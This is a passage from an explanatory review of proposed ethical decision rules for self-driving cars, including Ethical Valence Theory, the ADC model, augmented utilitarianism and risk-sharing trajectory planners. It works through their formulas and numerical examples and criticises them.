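In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) criticises systems that consult several moral theories but let only one of them settle each decision, and rejects the idea that moral conflict is mainly uncertainty about which single theory is right. On this pluralist view, the deaths of the five and the wrong done to the bystander both count, and a person can be sure of that and still find the choice hard. A pluralist could use the same table but read 0.6 and 0.4 as the importance of two values instead of the probability of two theories. This changes which arguments should affect the numbers. A proof that redirecting harm is never wrong in itself would remove the second column on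 either reading, but evidence that counting deaths is a sound principle would lower the 0.4 only for someone who thinks just one of the two can be right.

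## How can one decision rule combine several moral values with public acceptability?

A car's planner must choose one path even if its designers think several values matter. Goodall expected that cars would need to combine two or more moral theories, and mentioned radiation protection as a field that already does so. Regulators there require a good reason for any exposure, optimise exposure overall and limit each individual's dose. Goodall took the example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who matched these three requirements to virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology.

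Three groups of researchers have since proposed decision rules for cars that combine several moral values, and all three also want the public to find the car's behaviour acceptable. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) worked out the most detailed one, the Ethical Valence Theory, in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They thought that a car strictly following one moral theory might behave in ways people won't accept, and that a car copying public preferences would also copy public prejudice.

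### Claims, valences and profiles

In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car. The worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim, so a pedestrian often has a stronger claim than a passenger, who is protected by a seat belt and the car's body. Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable the public would find it to favour that person. A moral profile is the rule for deciding between conflicting claims, taking the valences into account.

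Evans and colleagues leave the choice of ranking to others, but they give an example based on surveys in which Western respondents preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. It ranks young pedestrians highest, followed by old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, adult pedestrians, and adults in vehicles. "Young" means up to 18 and "old" means 65 or over.

They also give two example profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user unless doing so would put the car's passengers at severe risk. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless doing so would put a higher-ranked road user at severe risk. Both allow some loyalty to the passengers, who may see the car as acting on their behalf.

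The theory draws heavily on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who rejects a principle must object to what it would do to them or to another individual. They can't object that it makes the world worse overall, or combine their complaint with other people's. Evans and colleagues adopt this restriction, so their car compares individual claims and never adds them up. Scanlon's moral agent asks which principles people could reject, but the car's designers have to do this for it when they choose the profile.

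Refusing to add up claims prevents many small harms from outweighing one grave harm, but it can also make the number of people harmed irrelevant when the harms are equal. With the example ranking, an altruistic car would protect one young pedestrian over ten adult ones. This is awkward for a theory meant to track public opinion, since the preference for saving more lives is among the most robust survey findings. Numbers matter only when the car ranks groups. The group with more high-ranking members comes first, so two young pedestrians outrank one.

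### From a dilemma to a decision

In normal driving, a standard planner controls the car. The car has three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. If every available action would break at least one of these duties, the car classifies the situation as a dilemma and switches to the ethical algorithm. Avoiding harm then takes priority over traffic rules, so the car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone.

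The algorithm estimates the harm to each road user *k* from the change in their velocity:

$$h_k = c_k\,\lVert v_f - v_k\rVert,\qquad c_k=\frac{1}{1-p_k}$$

Here *v_k* is the person's velocity before the crash and *v_f* their velocity after it. The constant *c_k* stands for vulnerability, and *p_k* is the probability of a serious injury in that type of collision. The constant is 1.11 when *p_k* is 10% and 2 when *p_k* is 50%. When two vehicles collide, the algorithm treats them as moving on together and calculates *v_f* from their masses and speeds, so people in the lighter vehicle undergo the larger change in velocity. When the car hits a pedestrian, the algorithm treats the pedestrian as taking on the car's speed and the car as not slowing down, so it calculates zero harm to the passengers.

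The car may not end up where it steers. Evans and colleagues give each action an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of turning into each of the neighbouring actions. An action at the edge of the range has a 90% chance of success. The expected harm of action *a* to person *k* is the average over the possible results *s′*:

$$E[h_k\mid a]=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h_k(s')$$

To define severe risk, the algorithm classifies a collision as severe if the difference in speed between the two parties exceeds a limit taken from injury studies. The limit is 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a frontal crash into a vehicle or a wall.

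An altruistic car first rules out every action that leads to a severe collision. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest expected harm to the highest-ranked road user, breaking ties in its passengers' favour. If no actions remain, it minimises its passengers' expected harm. An egoistic car instead minimises its passengers' harm among the remaining actions, and if there are none, it minimises the harm to road users who rank above its passengers.

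### One scene at two speeds

Evans and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that has three passengers and must hit a small oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest and the self-driving car's passengers rank lowest. The table gives the expected harms at two initial speeds.

| Initial speed | The car steers into | Speed difference | Harm to passengers | Harm to pedestrian | Harm to people in other car |
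|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Other car | 23.1 m/s | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 m/s | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 m/s | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 7.5 m/s | Other car | 14.87 m/s | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 m/s | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 m/s | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

The passengers' 2.46 comes entirely from the chance of missing the pedestrian. They suffer no harm if the car hits the pedestrian, 8.77 if it drifts into the other car and 15.80 if it drifts into the wall:

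$$0.8\times 0+0.1\times 8.77+0.1\times 15.80=2.46$$

Evans and colleagues mistakenly used an 80% chance of success to calculate the other two figures for the passengers at 15 m/s. Both figures are for edge actions, for which they specify a 90% chance and use it elsewhere. The corrected figures are 7.89 and 14.22, which don't change either profile's choice.

At 15 m/s, all three collisions count as severe. The altruistic car therefore protects its passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic car protects the pedestrian and hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, only the collision with the other car is severe, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. The cars thus behave as their profile names suggest in mild crashes, but do the opposite in severe ones.

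The switch is also abrupt. If the car would hit either the pedestrian or the wall at 25 to 28 km/h, both profiles steer it into the wall. Just above 28 km/h, the altruistic profile steers it into the pedestrian instead. A buyer who chose altruism to protect children might not expect 1 km/h to change what the car hits.

### Whose risk counts as severe?

Risk-averse altruism is supposed to stop protecting others when the passengers are at severe risk. But at 15 m/s, the algorithm classifies the collision with the pedestrian as severe because 14.1 exceeds 6.94, the limit for injuries to pedestrians, even though the passengers' harm is zero. The test measures the severity of the collision for whoever would be harmed most, which may not be the passengers.

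At 15 m/s, this probably makes no difference to the altruistic car. If the test applied only to the passengers, it would rule out hitting the wall and allow hitting the pedestrian. The published harms imply that hitting the other car would change the passengers' own speed by about 7.9 m/s, assuming both vehicles have the same vulnerability constant. That is just over the limit of 7.78 m/s, so hitting the pedestrian would be the only option left. If the oncoming car were slightly lighter, the altruistic car would hit it instead.

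The difference matters at 7.5 m/s, where the passengers' harm from hitting the other car is 5.10 if the car goes where it steers. Since the vulnerability constant is at least 1, their speed changes by at most 5.10 m/s, well below the limit, so a test of the passengers' risk would allow this collision too. The pedestrian's expected harm is 0.56 whether the car hits the wall or the other car, and the tie-break favours the passengers, who are harmed less by hitting the other car. The corrected car therefore hits the other car, with two people inside, although hitting the wall would have hurt nobody but its own passengers. The rule does not protect those two people because it includes only the harm to the highest-ranked person and the car's own passengers.

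The original test can also make the car harm the person it should protect. Suppose the car must hit either a child or an adult pedestrian at 10 m/s. Neither collision would hurt the passengers, but the adult is standing next to a wall that the car might hit by mistake. The algorithm classifies both options as severe, so it switches to protecting the passengers and steers into the child.

The harm estimates are doubtful because a claim is supposed to reflect a person's vulnerability, and they hardly do. At 15 m/s, a direct hit scores 15.71 for the pedestrian and 15.80 for the passengers who hit the wall, which seems to ignore the protection of seat belts and crumple zones. Evans and colleagues admit that their vulnerability constant is crude and attribute this to the lack of public data on crash speeds.

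### Age, helmets, prejudice and perception

The example ranking uses age, which German guidelines forbid. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ranking people by type of road user or by vulnerability instead. Removing age would affect their own example, because the other car outranks the self-driving car only because it has an occupant over 65. Without age, the two cars tie, and the egoistic car at 15 m/s has to protect only the pedestrian. The pedestrian's expected harm is the same whether the car hits the wall or the other car. If egoism breaks ties in the passengers' favour, as altruism does, the car would hit the other car.

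Age can also affect a decision by changing the strength of people's claims. Goodall cites crash statistics in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar car, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. An accurate estimate of injury would therefore make claims stronger or weaker by age and sex, even if the ranking ignored both. Evans and colleagues notice this for age and ask designers to be clear about whether a fact affects the claims or the ranking, but making that distinction doesn't settle whether designers should use the fact at all.

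Helmets raise a similar problem. Goodall thought many people would find it unfair for a car to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet to spare one without, because this targets those who paid for safety. A car that minimises harm would also hit whichever of two vehicles had the better safety rating. Evans and colleagues add that targeting riders with helmets discourages people from wearing them, which makes the roads more dangerous. Yet hitting the rider without a helmet seems to punish people for breaking the law.

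Unfairness is a stronger objection to hitting the rider with a helmet than the risk of discouraging helmet use. Suppose helmets save 200 lives in every 10,000 motorcycle crashes, and in 10 of those crashes a self-driving car must choose which of two riders to hit. Even if the car always killed the one with the helmet, wearing one would still be much safer. Riders might misjudge the odds and stop wearing helmets, but a rider who is hit for being careful has a complaint however rare these crashes are.

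Evans and colleagues suggest that designers might leave helmets out of the ranking, or survey the public about them. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because when two riders have the same rank, the car protects the one likely to be hurt more and so still hits the rider with the helmet. To treat the two equally, designers would also have to ignore helmets when estimating injury, and accept slightly more harm overall.

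The theory is also vulnerable to prejudice in the survey data. Evans and colleagues accept that if people in some culture were more willing to sacrifice the elderly, local surveys would show it and the valences would reflect it. They ask what designers should do if the data threaten civil rights, and answer only that law and ethical principles may limit which features count. Separating claims from valences helps an auditor see where a prejudice entered but doesn't remove it, because a high rank can still decide who gets hit.

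The algorithm assumes that the car observes its own state and everyone's position perfectly. Evans and colleagues concede that estimates of harm will be uncertain, but reply that their car's decisions also depend on valence. Valence can be even harder to observe. If the car mistakes a short adult pedestrian for a teenager, it moves that person from fifth place to first in the ranking. Although the formula for expected harm accounts for the chance that the car misses its target, the ranking has no way to account for a 70% chance that somebody is under 18.

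Evans and colleagues have tried the theory on this one simulated scene, at two speeds and with two profiles. They didn't ask the public whether the results were acceptable.

### Valences as weights

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues that a car has no moral agency and does not understand what its numbers mean. It compares the car to a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but people will rightly call the result discrimination, so its designers must limit what it can do.

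In the new version, a valence is a numerical weight that also affects ordinary driving. The planner's penalty for getting close to or hitting someone is higher the stronger that person's claim is relative to the passengers'. A car behind a cyclist with a high valence would slow down or leave a wider gap long before any dilemma arose.

For dilemmas, Evans and colleagues now offer three rules inspired by moral theories:

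- A contractarian rule, after John Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm to anyone while keeping the others' harm below a danger threshold. The car must still obey traffic law and may not endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving onto the pavement. In 2020, avoiding harm took priority over traffic law.
- A utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm.
- An egalitarian rule multiplies each person's weighted harm by a measure of how unequal the options are for them, then minimises the sum.

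The utilitarian rule drops the ban on adding up claims. Applied to the 2020 scene at 15 m/s with equal weights, it gives totals of 14.21 for hitting the wall, 16.71 for the pedestrian and 23.71 for the other car, so the car hits the wall, which has the lowest total. If the passengers' weight rises by more than about 25%, the car hits the pedestrian instead. The car also hits the pedestrian under equal weights if the sum counts each occupant rather than each vehicle, because the harm from hitting the wall is then counted for three passengers.

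Evans and colleagues suggest setting the weights by listing standard cases with the desired result for each, then finding weights that produce those results. This is a sensible way to make a car consistent, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the car should do in each case, such as whether it should hit a wall. Evans and colleagues report no tests of the new version.

### Judging the driver, the act and the outcome

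According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, people judge behaviour by considering the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the rules, and what comes of it. These three components come from virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the ethicist Veljko Dubljević proposed building the model into cars as an alternative to relying on a single theory such as utilitarianism. Cecchini and Dubljević later developed it for automated driving in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*.

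Judgement is easy when the components agree, as when a conscientious ambulance driver drives carefully and the patient recovers. It is harder when a drug dealer carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital and the child dies.

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on everyday driving. The 274 participants, who all had at least a master's degree in philosophy, read two short stories and rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is running late to get their child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses it because of a minor accident. In the other, a man takes a cat to the vet.

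Following the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. But the cat story explained almost none of the variation in people's ratings, so Pflanzer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the school story alone and found the same pattern. In that story, a caring parent who sped up scored 4.6, about the same as an abusive parent who stopped.

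They suggest scoring a car from 0 to 1 on each component and weighting each score. A simple weighted sum would not reproduce their own results. Stopping at the light added 1.8 points for the abusive parent but 3.2 for the caring one, so no fixed weight for obeying the rules fits both.

Pflanzer and colleagues also sorted participants by the moral theory they favoured, and found no sign that this changed how much each component mattered. The sample was too narrow to support Dubljević's conclusion, in AlphaGalileo's press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, that "we can generalize the findings". Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, most respondents were North American, and all were philosophers. Every driver in the stories was human, which weakens NC State's (2025) claim that the implications are crucial for programming self-driving cars. Participants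 also knew how each trip ended, whereas a self-driving car's planner has only probabilities.

In a larger follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 professional ethicists, half as text and half as video. They again found no effect of preferred theory, this time with three groups of similar size, which supports the earlier finding that the schools of thought agree. But the importance of each component depended on the format, so it is less clear what they agree about.

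| Rise in rating due to | Philosophers, text (2025) | Ethicists, text (2026) | Ethicists, video (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Following the rules | 2.7 | −1.4 | 1.7 |
| Good outcome | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though participants may have seen the violations as trivial. Someone using the same story to decide how much weight a car gives to obeying the rules could get a positive or a negative number, depending on the year and the format.

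In a second experiment, 146 students watched five kinds of traffic scene on a 360-degree screen. All three components mattered, but character had by far the largest effect, at about 3 points, while the others had effects below 1 point. Character is also the hardest component to build into a car. Cecchini and colleagues suggest gentle braking and courtesy at junctions as substitutes, but the bad characters in the stories included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards a stray dog. People may dislike a pushy car for quite different reasons than they dislike these characters, and the studies did not ask participants to rate such a car.

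### Adding up attributes

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) introduced a third approach, intended for advanced AI in general. Augmented utilitarianism keeps the idea of maximising a total but lets that total include facts about the agent, the act and the context as well as the outcome. The formula for the total is called an ethical goal function. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, give its simplest form:

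$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(A_i(x))$$

Here *A_i(x)* is an attribute of situation *x*, such as physical harm or delay, *u_i* turns it into a value, and *w_i* is its weight. The sum resembles expected choiceworthiness, but the weights measure each attribute's importance to society rather than the probability that a moral theory is true. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) suggests that legislators could enact such a function. A manufacturer could then defend itself against a liability claim by showing that its car had followed the function.

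Gros and colleagues wanted to find out which attributes belong in the function. They drew up a list from medical ethics, where doctors also allocate scarce protection, and asked 100 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus to rate each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5. The participants saw both ordinary scenes and critical ones, in which serious harm was likely.

| Attribute | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
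|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Pedestrian's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The differences between the two kinds of scene were clearest for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. Gros and colleagues concluded that the weights may have to change with the level of danger. Unless the weights change gradually, this could bring back the abrupt switch in the Ethical Valence Theory. Participants also decided for themselves what "critical" meant.

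The method's main advantage over the Moral Machine is that people explained their answers. Someone who spares a child may think that children can't get out of the way, that they have lived less of their lives, or that their death would devastate more people. A car programmed with the reason that mattered could apply it to other cases, for example by also protecting a disabled adult who can't move quickly. Participants could also add to the list. About half thought the original was incomplete, and participants' suggestions led Gros and colleagues to include environmental harm and energy efficiency.

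Gros and colleagues have tested only this way of collecting attributes. They haven't estimated any weights or run the function in a car, and they say that their sample may be biased and that legislators should decide what to include. An engineer couldn't simply use the relevance scores as weights, because the right weight depends on the unit of each attribute. Suppose the engineer used the scores for ordinary scenes and counted a broken leg and an hour's delay as one unit each. The car would then break someone's leg if that saved its passengers more than about an hour and 40 minutes. If the engineer measured delay in days, the threshold would rise to more than a day and a half with the same scores.

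## How should risk be shared among road users in ordinary driving?

Most of the proposals so far matter only when a crash is imminent. Johannes Himmelreich doubted that cars would often face real trolley cases and drew attention to routine manoeuvres instead. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of his examples: approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view of it, and turning left across oncoming traffic.

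Suppose a parked van hides the kerb at the crossing, so a pedestrian could appear 10 metres ahead of the car. If the car immediately brakes hard, it can stop in time from 40 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. Slowing to 40 km/h for the last 100 metres delays the passengers by less than two seconds. A human driver weighs this up case by case, if at all, whereas a fleet of self-driving cars applies one policy to every approach. If its cars pass the crossing 10,000 times a day, its designers are weighing a total of five hours of delay a day against the chance that somebody steps out.

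Engineers usually try to make collisions as rare as possible, while the survey researchers asked who should be harmed when one happens. Krügel and Uhl argue that how a car drives has to depend on both the probability and the severity of a crash. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, supporters of Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries, replace junctions with roundabouts because crashes there, though more frequent, are slower and less severe.

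Some critics of trolley cases expected people to judge risks quite differently from outcomes that are certain. Krügel and Uhl tested this in three studies with 1,011 people in the United States, each of whom saw one dilemma. In the standard case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. Support fell gradually as the chance of escape rose, reaching 49% when that chance was 80%. At that point one person dies on average either way, so people who only count expected deaths should be indifferent.

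These answers imply that the typical respondent's *k*, the extra weight on a death one causes, is about 1. Someone with a *k* of 2 would stop diverting the trolley once the five had a 60% chance of escaping. The pattern was almost the same when a self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one, with accident probabilities of 1% or less. People's judgements about diverting a threat therefore seem to carry over to small risks better than the critics expected, though the studies did not test cases like the footbridge.

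### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that shares out risk in all kinds of traffic. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user, including the people in the car.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
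3. It takes the paths in the highest level that isn't empty and calculates the cost of each.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

Risk is again probability times harm, *R = pH*. To find *p*, a neural network predicts where each road user will be and how uncertain that prediction is. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury. For a collision between road users *A* and *B*, the harm to *A* is

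$$H=\frac{1}{1+\exp(c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}})},\qquad \Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here *m_A* and *m_B* are the masses, and *Δv_A* is the change in *A*'s velocity. The road users' relative speed, *u*, depends on how fast each is moving and the angle of the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people with and without a vehicle's protection. They deliberately left out age and gender, which avoids some of the problems with the Ethical Valence Theory.

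Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. The collision therefore puts the cyclist at far greater risk than the car's passenger, even before the formula adjusts for the cyclist's lack of protection. Each person's risk changes along the car's path, so the planner uses the highest value for each.

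Like a speed limit, the maximum acceptable risk restricts how much danger people may cause in order to arrive sooner. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum, so the car stays behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner must still choose one, but it does so based only on risk, not comfort or travel time.

A maximum risk for each path does not limit the risk that builds up over many journeys. Suppose the maximum is a one in ten million chance of serious injury, and cars pass a cyclist at that risk 50 times a day, 250 days a year. The cyclist's chance of serious injury is then about 1 in 800 a year, even though every car obeys the rule.

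For valid paths, the planner adds the costs of risk, discomfort and delay. The cost of risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. With *n* road users, the terms are:

- **Lowest total risk:** $J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ is the average risk per person. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
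- **Equality:** $J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$ is the average difference between two people's risks.
- **Protection of the worst-off:** $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, with *γ* at least 1, depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer on that path.
- **Responsibility:** $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$ reduces the cost of endangering people who are responsible for the danger. The value of *rᵢ* runs from 0 to just under 1.

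The first formula in the preprint ends with *J_B* instead of *J_R*. This appears to be a misprint, because the first and last terms would cancel and the accompanying text describes *J_R*.

The responsibility term also seems to need the factor 1/*n*. Without it, the planner could violate Geisslinger and colleagues' claim that it will never increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. With two road users, *J_B* includes only half of each person's risk, so subtracting 0.6 of the risk to a cyclist with a responsibility of 0.6 would improve a path's score the more it endangered the cyclist. The example below therefore divides *J_R* by *n* as well.

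### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car can take either of two paths past a cyclist. The risks in this example are invented, and they are much higher than in real traffic to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average risk, *J_B* | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Difference in risk, *J_E* | 0.08 | 0 |

Path A has the lower total risk, and path B spreads risk more equally. If these are the only two principles, the planner chooses A when the weight on equality is less than an eighth of the weight on total risk, and B when it is more. With equal weights, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.07, so the planner chooses B, which has the lower score. A maximum acceptable risk could also rule out paths before the weights are applied. A maximum of 0.08 rules out A, and one of 0.05 rules out both and keeps the car behind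 the cyclist if that is safe enough.

Adding a term to protect the worst-off changes the planner's choice. Suppose the worst possible harm is 0.5 on path A, where the car might hit the cyclist, and 0.7 on path B, where there is a 10% chance that it hits a parked lorry and injures the passenger. With equal weights and *γ* = 1, the total is 0.64 for A and 0.77 for B, so the planner now chooses A, which has the lower total. The new term dominates because it doesn't multiply the harm by a probability. Raising *γ* to 8 makes the term much smaller, and the planner chooses B again, with a total of 0.128 against 0.144 for A.

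Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence. The "worst-off" person under the planner's rule may also not be the one at highest risk. On path A, the cyclist faces a higher risk than anyone does on path B, so a rule that minimised the highest risk would choose B. The planner's rule can instead favour A to spare the passenger a more severe but less likely injury.

The equality term has a more serious flaw. Suppose path C leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.10 but raises the passenger's from 0.02 to 0.10. Nobody benefits, yet with equal weights on total risk and equality, C gets a better (lower) score than A, 0.10 against 0.14. Philosophers call this levelling down. Whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk, these two terms together favour raising the safest person's risk, however many people are involved. *Considering Perspectives for Automated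 Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader objection, raised by Kirchmair and Paulo in 2023, that some of the principles may directly oppose each other.

Another way to protect people in greater danger is to make the penalty for endangering someone rise faster than their probability of death, as Goodall suggests in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). One simple version squares each person's risk before adding the results. The totals are then 0.0104 for A, 0.0098 for B and 0.02 for C, so the planner chooses B, which protects the cyclist. It would never choose C over A, because raising anyone's risk always raises the total.

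Neither version accounts for who benefits from the risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* lists seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they help decide on it, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. On path A, the cyclist bears most of the risk, the passenger gets a quicker trip, and the manufacturer decides. The risk would count the same in either version if the car were making room for the cyclist's benefit.

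### Should responsibility lower a person's protection?

Geisslinger and colleagues distinguish three sources of responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area each road user could physically and legally reach, and may assign a road user responsibility for a collision outside that user's area. The second is driving a heavy vehicle, which brings more danger into traffic, so everyone in a motor vehicle has a small share of responsibility. The third is having more opportunity to avoid the crash, as the driver behind usually has in a rear-end collision.

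Suppose the cyclist in the example has broken a rule and has a responsibility of 0.5. Half of the cyclist's risk then drops out of the average, which becomes 0.035 for path A and 0.0525 for path B. Suppose also that the weight on equality is 15% of the weight on total risk, and that we leave out the worst-off term. The car would take path B without the responsibility adjustment, but with it the car takes path A and leaves the cyclist with the higher risk.

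One argument for the adjustment is deterrence. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. But the cars would still brake for them, so a small reduction in their protection is unlikely to deter them. The argument from fairness is stronger. If a car has to endanger either a cyclist who is riding correctly or a driver who has just run a red light, the cyclist can reasonably ask that the car take the driver's violation into account.

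The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whom Geisslinger and colleagues cite, argues that responsibility is hard to determine. Someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that an algorithm has to work with limited information. That is true, but it doesn't show that the algorithm should lower people's protection when it can't determine whether they have an excuse. A child in the back of a heavy car also did nothing to deserve less protection.

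Even when someone is clearly at fault, fairness supports the adjustment more in some cases than in others. It can justify protecting a careful cyclist before a careless driver, but it is much less clear that it justifies passing a careless cyclist more closely so that a passenger is safer or arrives sooner. The planner's formula treats these cases alike because it gives less weight to any risk borne by the responsible person.

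### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

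Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. Both the selfish and the ethical planner reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The car's risk was similar under both, but the ethical planner reduced the risk to others much further, especially to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable road users to the car, with a benefit to those users that exceeded the loss to the car.

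The simulated crashes provide weaker support, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the similarity to errors in their risk model and the small number of crashes. So far, the ethical planner's clearest advantage is in the risk estimates it was programmed to minimise.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied the same principles, again leaving out responsibility, to a system that learns by trial and error. The system earned rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, with a separate limit on its ethical cost. Dangerous moments are rare in traffic recordings, so Li and Okhrin replayed them more often during training. They trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's data and tested it on 75 others. The table shows its average risks under the strictest and loosest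 limits.

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for risk | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish cost, limit 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical cost, limit 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish cost, limit 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical cost, limit 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the car safer. That was true under the strict limit, but under the loose limit the car was safer with the selfish version. The comparison is also uneven. The selfish cost includes only the car's risk, while the ethical cost adds up several terms, so the same limit may force the ethical version to drive more cautiously in general.

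The training method also mattered. In a simpler version with no memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost left other people at more risk than the selfish cost did at all three limits.

### Risk from the other side of the windscreen

The planners above estimate everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that other people may see the situation quite differently. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not know what it will do next.

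Their planner therefore estimates how well each road user can predict the car's movements, and includes this uncertainty in that person's risk. They compared an egoistic version, which minimised only the car's risk, with an altruistic version, which minimised only other people's, and a collective version, which gave the two equal weight. They tested these versions in 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning at a T-junction and motorway driving.

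Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it raised the car's risk so much. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass.

These figures depend on assumptions about what other people can predict. Tolksdorf and colleagues set other people's uncertainty by hand at three levels, since good models of it don't exist yet, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Their measure also combines two kinds of harm, because a driver who can't predict the car may brake suddenly and cause a crash, or may only get a fright. Both matter morally, but a planner that treats fright as danger could put one person at real risk to avoid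 startling another.

The method can also disadvantage attentive people. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This makes sense for safety, but it leaves attentive drivers less room than inattentive ones. This is a milder version of the helmeted motorcyclist's complaint.

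### Where people would place the car

Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car in ordinary traffic. On a screen, participants could move the car sideways between two other road users, in 99 steps. The closer it was to one of them, the more likely it was to hit them. The total probability of a collision was very small, and lowest exactly in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw only one of 29 situations, which differed in the number of people in the other cars.

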